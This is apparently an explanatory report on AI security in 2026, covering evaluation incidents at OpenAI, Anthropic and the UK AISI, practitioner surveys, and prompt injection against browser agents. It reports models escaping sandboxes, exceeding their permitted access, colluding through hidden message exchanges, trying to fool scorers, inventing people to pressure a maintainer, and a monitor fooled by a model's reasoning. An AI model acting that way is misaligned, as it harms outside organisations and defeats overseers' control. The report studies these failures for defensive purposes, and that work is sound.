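
By 5 December, he seemed likely to get his wish. No publicly known attack on coding agents had done damage close to the scale his comparison implies. The Cline compromise came closest in form, since a prompt injection led to unwanted software on thousands of machines, but it did little harm. The year's breaches by models under test were serious for other reasons and didn't depend on a stranger hijacking somebody's coding agent. Willison never said how much damage would count, so a borderline case could be disputed.

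A year without a disaster should change people's minds somewhat. Suppose one person put the chance of a disaster in 2026 at 50% and another put it at 5%. A year without one is about half as likely on the first view as on the second (50% against 95%), so a neutral observer should roughly halve the odds in favour of the first. An observer who began with even odds would still give the first view about a one-in-three chance.

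### The PHP emergency

Ordinary software has a similar problem. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word leaked early, and many feared that attackers with AI tools would move faster than site owners could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

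By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. Five days without such reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone who breaks into a website may wait months before using the access.

Before October, nobody had shown that PHP was free of serious flaws. Site owners relied on it because it had mostly worked and they expected a quick patch when it didn't. A security engineer who criticises AI companies for shipping products with unknown weaknesses has to admit that most of the web also runs on software that has them.

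A correct fix for a PHP flaw stops every attack on that flaw, and a website's owner can check the version number to confirm that it is installed. But the fix protects each site only once its owner installs it, and with so many sites, some will take months. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, by contrast, reached all its customers at once, but they could not tell how much of the underlying weakness remained.

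Rapid patching also depends on defenders hearing about a flaw before attackers find it. That was more likely when finding a critical flaw in widely used software took rare skill and a lot of time. The researchers who audited PHP used models that the public can pay to use, so an attacker could run a similar audit without reporting the results.

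## What the 2026 evaluation incidents revealed about laboratory practice

In 2026, AI models being tested at several organisations got past their isolation, or used internet access that testers had granted or left open, and acted against real companies and people without being told to. The tests measured hacking ability, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that ship with commercial products so they could see the most the models could do.

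The organisations then published detailed accounts of what their staff knew and decided at each stage. Outsiders rarely get such a close look at how an AI laboratory judges that something is safe enough to continue.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The most damaging case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Most of the harmful activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

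| Date | What people knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and gaining internet access, both against the rules | Took no action that reached the leaders of the later response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
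| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
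| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the evaluation and contacted Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed publicly that its models were responsible |

The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. By then Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

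Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The staff on call on 27 June have a partial defence, because an alert about suspicious network activity is easy to misjudge during a test that is supposed to produce hacking. They also investigated and found the agents' message exchange. Stopping that run might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in came from evaluations that OpenAI started on or after 7 July. It would have helped only if someone had then asked how the agents had got so far.

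The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had just found that its models had taken over part of its research infrastructure. It repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted two days later. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message exchange and found another way to the internet. Anderson's panel described the same problem in 1972, after 250 repairs to an operating system failed to stop the next penetration team.

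Some people at OpenAI also knew more than its decision-makers did. One team had seen the message exchange in May, and on-call responders saw it again in June, but OpenAI writes that the exchange's existence "was not apparent" to the leaders handling the July incident.

The sighting in May was perhaps the best chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI began training the research model in May or June, and the agents that rebuilt the message exchange in July had trained while the first exchange was available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of unauthorised cooperation.

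### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

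Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which would be an excellent failure rate on most benchmarks. But the six included runs that reached several hundred rows of a company's production data and one that put malicious software on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Without Anthropic's search, these break-ins would probably never have appeared in any incident record.

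The search had also missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs it hadn't checked. They included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

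Finding all four incidents is only a limited check on the search. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four, which is too high to rule out that miss rate at the usual 5% threshold. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Checking every route to the internet before each evaluation could have exposed the mistake. Watching the runs as they happened could also have exposed it, but Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

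Anthropic's pre-release audits for misaligned behaviour had found no sign of anything this severe. The audits may have been accurate about the situations they covered, but the company had never tested a model on hacking exercises like the misconfigured ones, which gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within their permitted scope.

### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

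| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, is thousands of times higher than the rate in Anthropic's search. The two rates measure different things, since Anthropic's covers many kinds of test and several models, most of which may never have tried to use the internet. AISI's runs also weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

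In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

Mythos 5 didn't solve the challenge in any of the runs where it misbehaved, according to a reader's summary of AISI's technical findings posted under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

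AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. This fits Vaughan's normalization of deviance better than most of the cases people apply the term to, because AISI had relied on a record without incidents with weaker models instead of assessing stronger ones.

Once AISI noticed the problem, it acted faster than either company.

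| Incident | Activity began | Discovered | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 8 July | 20 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, then an OpenAI security alert |
| Anthropic's first three | April onwards | 24 July | A search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | A second look for missed transcripts |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | General security monitoring |

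AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour. But neither AISI nor the two companies caught these incidents through monitoring built to watch evaluations as they ran.

### A bad design or a misaligned model

Security specialists mostly blamed the containment. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, from iximiuz Labs, said that "containers don't contain", referring to the common method of isolating programs that still share one operating system kernel. Alderson's essay attributed the escapes to a habit of treating security like AI safety. On this view, a competent review should have rejected OpenAI's design before any model ran inside it.

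OpenAI replies that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that its agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. A reviewer could have seen the risk without knowing about those flaws. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated from each other, yet they all depended on one shared service that could reach the outside world. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism warns against this kind of sharing. A reviewer who asked what would happen if the service had an undiscovered flaw would have found that a single failure could defeat the isolation.

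OpenAI was using ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software, to find the upper limit of an unreleased model's ability. That purpose makes the sandbox design look worse, because the sandbox was safe only if the model could not break out of it, and nobody could know that before running the test.

Not every security specialist was alarmed. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) urged colleagues to keep the event in perspective but accepted that AI has made advances in offensive security.

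The laboratories accept much of the criticism of their security, but they also blame the models. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company names four kinds of misaligned behaviour:

- cheating to get a better score, which researchers call reward hacking;
- persisting with tasks that appeared impossible;
- communicating with other agents without permission;
- taking on goals that other agents suggested.

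OpenAI has good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the misbehavior. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. Other AISI agents misbehaved even with all the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

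Anthropic revised its explanation of its incidents within six weeks. On 30 July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems around it were simulated, and Anthropic took those statements at face value. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

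By then its researchers had run experiments in which they restarted the models partway through the original runs, changed some of the evidence the models saw and watched what they did next. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, although the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often after seeing clues that it had no authorisation.

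The experiments also overturned an encouraging finding. In July, Anthropic had drawn "cautious optimism" from one run in which its newest model, an internal research model, stopped on its own when it realised its target was real. When the researchers reran that moment, the model continued the attack most of the time.

Anthropic now describes the models as reckless and prone to biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It suspects that flawed training tasks contributed. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that could be cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to a greater degree than the publicly available models they tested. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and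 didn't find one.

Each diagnosis explains some incidents better than others. Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so better security alone would have prevented them. AISI's network worked as intended, and the more important causes there were the models' conduct and the decision to allow them internet access.

The two diagnoses also lead to different standards for a fix. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its products, which is a large improvement by machine learning standards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a hundredfold reduction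 had applied evenly to them, about seven would still have taken part. Seven might have been enough for the attack, because a single agent found the first usable Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

### What the laboratories changed

The organisations made some of the same changes, including more isolation, live monitoring and checks that a test can be solved by permitted means.

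- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It moved risky workloads into stronger sandboxes, restricted their network access and set clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it.
- Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It added a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models without the usual cyber safeguards must now commit to similar precautions.
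- AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and auditing its past evaluations.

Under Anthropic's rules for testers, prompts should now tell a model that it must not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. If a model is told it has no access but does, it has a reason to conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the simulation.

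OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, responders found a real problem but judged that the activity could continue. The new rule would not have allowed this if the alert had counted as severe. Like Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

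The evidence for the new monitoring is weaker. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But while investigating that same incident, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. A machine learning researcher would object that this is testing on the training data.

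Anthropic tried several of its own safeguards on its first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's classifiers | Would have blocked two |
| New after-the-fact monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

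The last monitor failed because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that reads a model's explanations can detect the model's intent, but it can also repeat the model's mistakes. Auto mode's classifier avoids this weakness because it never reads Claude's explanations, but it would still have missed one incident.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well the 30% figure predicts their behaviour on real systems. Anthropic has added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release auditing but expects that other gaps remain.

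In early April, before anyone had discovered the incidents, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide programme to strengthen the company's defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company wrote in August. Anthropic had recognised that its models' growing abilities called for stronger security, and it had accepted substantial product delays to get it. But it hadn't applied the same reasoning to the tests that measured those abilities, above all to tests run by other companies.

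Anthropic's checks on its training environments had gaps too. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks or openings for cheating, and restored those only after repairing them. But it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. At the end of August it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and keeping some high-risk environments paused until someone could review them by hand, and others needed an updated classifier.

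### Outside reviews and the questions they left out

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the organisations that made them, but OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked together on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

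Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. The team significantly expanded and revised its findings after each extra visit.

In explaining the motive, OpenAI stresses that the agents were trying to find answers online. The reviewers added to this account, concluding that most of the agents attacking Hugging Face wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents thought the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

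OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his own summary of the review, lists what the agreement excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security compromise extended;
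- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its repairs.

The review covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the May sighting, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The decision to let the run continue was made within that period, on 27 June, but none of the seven questions concerned OpenAI's own decisions. The reviewers also did not see OpenAI's technical report before its publication or check its claims, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the judgements that matter most to laboratory practice.

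The reviewers also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. Because they had too much material to read themselves, they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review. The reviewers state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the reviewers acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that a harsh review might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that such concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but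 that they stand by their findings.

Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how independent *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was. One thought it resembled an earlier OpenAI inquiry that the reader regarded as a cover-up. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the reviewers return for more data. Both have a point, because the reviewers had good access to the agents' behaviour but almost none to the management decisions. Their work therefore deserves more trust on the agents' behaviour than on those decisions.

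METR's two reviews of Anthropic that autumn dealt with broader risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much more confidential evidence, but readers can't see most of what mattered.

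| Review | What METR could examine | What the company could control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident, August | Transcripts, agents' messages and interviews | The scope, and the release of non-public information |
| Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic's internal report alone | Publication itself; it asked for no redactions |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed, November | Extensive confidential evidence | The release of non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

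Anthropic said the November redactions protected information that could help its competitors, which is plausible, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't inspect, much as buyers trust a Common Criteria evaluator, except that there is no published standard for how METR should reach a verdict.

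According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation requires access to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The OpenAI reviewers had the transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own four incidents is broader than OpenAI's was. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period, lets employees share confidential information, and gives METR an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

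## What surveys and interviews say about the people who build and secure AI

If software security and machine learning are two cultures, people's training should help predict which failures worry them and how they respond. Several groups of researchers have asked practitioners about this and found a gap in knowledge. But they also found security staff who thought attacks on models were far-fetched, and model builders who distrust statistical defences as much as Willison does.

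### Three studies from before today's agents

The three best-known studies predate today's AI agents. Most participants built classifiers, forecasting models or recommendation systems. The attacks they discussed included altered inputs and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the examples a model learns from.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them cybersecurity firms. At each one they spoke to the developer who built the models and to the person responsible for security, who in small organisations was sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they didn't secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction puts it at 25 of 28, which seems to count the three without a usable answer as a no.)

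The security staff were hardly better prepared than the developers. One analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many assumed that popular machine learning libraries had already been tested for security because large companies publish them. One machine learning engineer didn't expect any system to be immune to attack, but wanted to know its expected performance and the worst possible outcome. Asking about expected performance is typical of machine learning, but a security engineer would ask about the worst outcome too.

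Kumar and colleagues included no startups, and 22 of the 28 organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. The organisations in the sample should therefore have been better defended than most.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) draws on 139 anonymous questionnaires from practitioners recruited through the researchers' own contacts and online communities. Of the respondents, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning and 34.5% reported knowledge of security. While 17.3% had seen somebody get around an AI system at work, only five people described something the researchers could classify as an attack on machine learning, and two of them doubted it was deliberate.

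Some answers suggest that people can see the same event in two ways. Six people thought that altered inputs were a relevant problem but not a security problem. One of them suggested overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Still, half of the participants thought an attack in the next year was unlikely, which was reasonable given how few incidents were known. The sample probably overstates awareness, since some people who declined to take part said they knew too little or found the subject irrelevant.

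### Why the defences were missing

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why so few companies defended their models. They hired the participants, one of whom is quoted in the title, through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place.

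Lack of knowledge was part of the reason. The participants mostly learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses taught them about passwords and phishing. One participant believed that an attacker would need deep access to the company's systems to use an adversarial example, although the model accepted inputs through an exposed interface.

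They also lacked tools. Many said they would look for a defence in the software libraries they already used, but none knew of one. Their usual tests measured accuracy and similar averages. One participant encouraged colleagues to break a model by promising "a treat" if they succeeded, but trying whatever inputs come to mind is unlikely to find the calculated ones that attackers use.

Incentives worked against defences as well. Projects had tight deadlines, specialists were expensive, and some defences made models less accurate. One participant said a bank wouldn't give up accuracy, so the security staff would have to adapt rather than the modellers.

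In most cases nobody had the job of protecting the model. Some participants felt responsible anyway, while others said it was up to the security team, the web developers or the company's owner. One had never worked on a project with the company's security team and said the two lived in "two different sets of worlds".

The clearest exception was a data scientist at a defence contractor who took attacks seriously because the team saw them "all the time". The data scientist also had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. This is only one case, but it suggests that working where attacks are common can matter more than a person's original field.

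Mink and colleagues looked for causes and didn't try to measure how common each one was. Their participants were mostly young men, and people who take freelance work may have less contact with security teams than other employees.

### Whether training predicts concern

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-cultures idea more directly by surveying professionals about their backgrounds and their concern about attacks on machine learning. People with security education or work experience were more likely to be concerned. A machine learning background had no statistically significant relationship with concern.

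This is the result that the two-cultures account predicts, but only 12 people took part. Ten had worked in machine learning, which left two for comparison. The p-value, the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed, was 0.035 for security work and 0.056 for machine learning work. Only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the difference between them is too small to mean much. The researchers also ran six such tests, and neither security result would have met the threshold under the standard correction, which divides 0.05 by six. They recruited some participants at a 2023 cybersecurity conference, so even this 2026 paper provides little evidence about people who work on current agents.

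Grosse and colleagues found something similar in a larger sample. The 15 participants from IT security companies rated three kinds of attack as more relevant than other participants did, and people who knew more about machine learning security were more concerned about individual attacks.

The number of defences an organisation had rose with its past exposure to attacks, the expected risk of another, and how long it had used AI, but not with its size. The link with exposure may run in both directions, because a company with better monitoring will also notice more attacks.

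A stronger test of the two-cultures account would give people from both fields the same evidence, such as no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, and ask whether they would release the product. None of these studies did that. They measured awareness of attacks, not how much evidence people require before release.

### Who owns the security of an agent

The best recent evidence about agents comes from interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams, reported in *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026). Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and then described how their team had tried to control one risk. The table shows the obstacles to reducing risks.

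| Obstacle | Developers who described it |
|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 22 of 35 |
| Limited ownership of the risk | 15 of 35 |
| Loss of agent performance | 12 of 35 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 of 35 |
| Time pressure | 9 of 35 |
| Extra computing time and cost | 6 of 35 |
| Other teams with different priorities | 6 of 35 |

Agents make it harder to settle who is responsible for what, because one product may combine models, tools and other agents from several teams. One developer's agent depended on a tool that had a vulnerability. The team responsible for the tool didn't consider the vulnerability a priority, so the developer's team had to find a way round it. Another developer said, "I'm the tech guy", and regarded regulatory concerns as somebody else's job.

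Many of these developers reasoned like security engineers. Seventeen of the 35 worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on language models too. One called such a control "another point of failure", which is close to Bhattarai and Vu's objection to probabilistic compliance. Another made sure that an agent never used a confidential sales database together with Google Search, which follows the same logic as Willison's lethal trifecta. Yet the developers commonly described using another model as a check, and 13 said that mature controls for agents didn't exist yet.

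All 35 developers worked for one large company and had already tried to reduce risks in their products, so developers elsewhere may be less aware of such risks. The counts also come from open-ended conversations, so a developer who didn't mention time pressure may still have been under it.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found in interviews that teams put quality and correctness ahead of security. They got much of their security indirectly from the system's design, for example by giving agents read-only access, which prevents them from changing data but not from leaking it.

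Companies often still rely on people to approve releases. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on 16 interviews at 12 companies. Four of the companies could do more with agents in experiments than they allowed in production. Work still had to pass human review before release, and reviewers find it harder to keep up as agents produce more. The study recruited interviewees through professional networks and relied on their descriptions of their own companies' practices, without observing those practices.

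None of these studies measured how often security staff can stop a release. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites the closest evidence, a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 37% of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment. But that process might be a checklist that a product manager can overrule, and the question covers tools that organisations adopt as well as those they build.

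### How experts ranked the priorities

*AI Security Priorities* is a field-wide agenda that appeared in July 2026. Researchers at the security company Irregular and the policy institute RAND gathered the rankings in four steps:

1. They interviewed five experts, out of 30 invited, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects.
2. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects.
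3. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. Two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project.

They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

$$\frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, and frameworks for controlling agents' permissions ranked third. Technical security standards ranked seventh in the published list of cost-effective projects but were not in the top ten for importance.

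Standards scored 32.5 for importance, close to the 35.2 of the project in tenth place, so the ranking doesn't show that experts consider standards unimportant. Before averaging, the researchers converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which gives a single top rating a large effect. If one of the 14 experts had rated standards 5 instead of 4, the average would have risen by at least 6.4 points, enough to pass tenth place.

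The rankings also can't show whether the two fields have different priorities, because the workshop counted "Cybersecurity & AI" as a single area of expertise. The agenda does advise bringing the two fields together. It describes machine learning researchers as thinking in terms of "evaluations, benchmarks, and scaling laws", and security practitioners as better at analysing a particular system and demonstrating how to break into it. These descriptions are the judgement of experienced people, but the workshop didn't test them.

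Irregular, which built the misconfigured test environments in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, sells red-teaming and audits, and the agenda ranks specifications for red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

### Commercial pressure and job incentives

A rival explanation is that people in both fields would accept much the same evidence if they had the same deadlines, budgets and responsibilities. Security engineers often answer for break-ins, while developers have to ship a product that works.

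Software companies' own history supports this explanation. Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy* was written by someone who worked on Internet Explorer in the 1990s, when Microsoft was racing Netscape to dominate the browser market. Microsoft's ActiveX feature let websites use Windows components that nobody had designed for untrusted sites, and its main protection was a prompt asking the user to approve. Microsoft made this mistake without a machine learning culture. The writer, who has worked in security since then, sees companies repeating it with AI agents.

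The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web servers in 2001. According to Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, the company responded by halting new software development for two months in 2002 and pairing its developers with security experts to fix known bugs. This grew into a formal process for secure development, and reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, though such counts depend on how hard people look. Developers changed how they worked within months, once managers gave them the time and help.

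Incentives can also favour security. Eleven of the IBM developers gave a risk higher priority because ignoring it could bring legal or financial penalties. Security companies have a commercial reason to recommend more testing and auditing.

Lack of knowledge mattered as well as incentives. The participant who offered a treat for breaking a model wanted to find its failures but didn't know how to look for an attacker's inputs. Kumar and colleagues' security analysts had good professional reasons to worry about attacks, yet many wrongly assumed that the libraries were safe. More time or money would have helped these people only if somebody had also taught them what to look for. None of the studies examined a frontier laboratory, so we can't tell from them whether the staff who dismissed alerts in 2026 lacked knowledge, time or authority.

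Gary McGraw's career shows how hard it is to separate training from incentives. He says in McGraw and Farrow's *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024) that he published research on neural networks in 1989 and knew nothing about security when he joined a software company in the 1990s. He learned about security because the company had a government grant to find flaws in code automatically. After he retired, he returned to machine learning and concluded that deep learning researchers were "clueless" about security.

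Like Anderson, McGraw doesn't accept failed attacks as proof that a system is secure. "You cannot pen test your way to security", he said, referring to penetration testing. In the same interview he claimed that language models can't reason. That now looks wrong, but his objection to testing doesn't depend on it, or on his current job, since he no longer has a product to ship or a security team to fund. He learned to distrust clean test results in an earlier job and still distrusts them.

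## How laboratories justify releases and what rules are proposed

In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Fortune reported that security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could steer the agent. Brave, which makes a rival browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to this kind of attack, known as prompt injection. OpenAI kept offering the agent after writing on 22 December that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

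Laboratories rarely say how safe a product has to be before they release it, so outsiders have to work out the standard from the reasons the laboratories give.

### Why OpenAI kept its browser agent on sale

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) justifies releasing the agent mainly on the grounds that the company can find attacks before criminals do. Much as it later did with GPT-Red, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, then trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked and adjusted the other safeguards. An attack found this way had just led OpenAI to release a new version of the agent to all Atlas users.

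OpenAI's implied standard is that attacks keep getting harder and more expensive. It doesn't say what attack success rate the agent had to meet, or what rate would lead it to switch the agent off. It writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging", but two months later it introduced Lockdown Mode, which comes closer to such a guarantee by removing features.

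OpenAI also advises users to protect themselves by staying logged out of websites where possible, checking confirmation requests carefully and avoiding broad instructions such as telling the agent to deal with all their email. This advice is sensible, but it makes security depend partly on the user, and most of the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code study approved a dangerous command.

OpenAI says agents "are designed to ask" before they complete a purchase or send an email. A security engineer would want to know whether ordinary code enforces this or the model has learned to do it, because a hijacked model may skip this step.

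Google had published a clearer position on that point earlier in 2025. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Díaz, Kern and Olive recommend two layers of defence. Ordinary code outside the model enforces fixed limits, and training and classifiers handle cases the limits don't cover. For example, the code might block any purchase above $500 and ask the user about purchases between $100 and $500. The paper describes how an agent should work and doesn't show that every Google product works that way.

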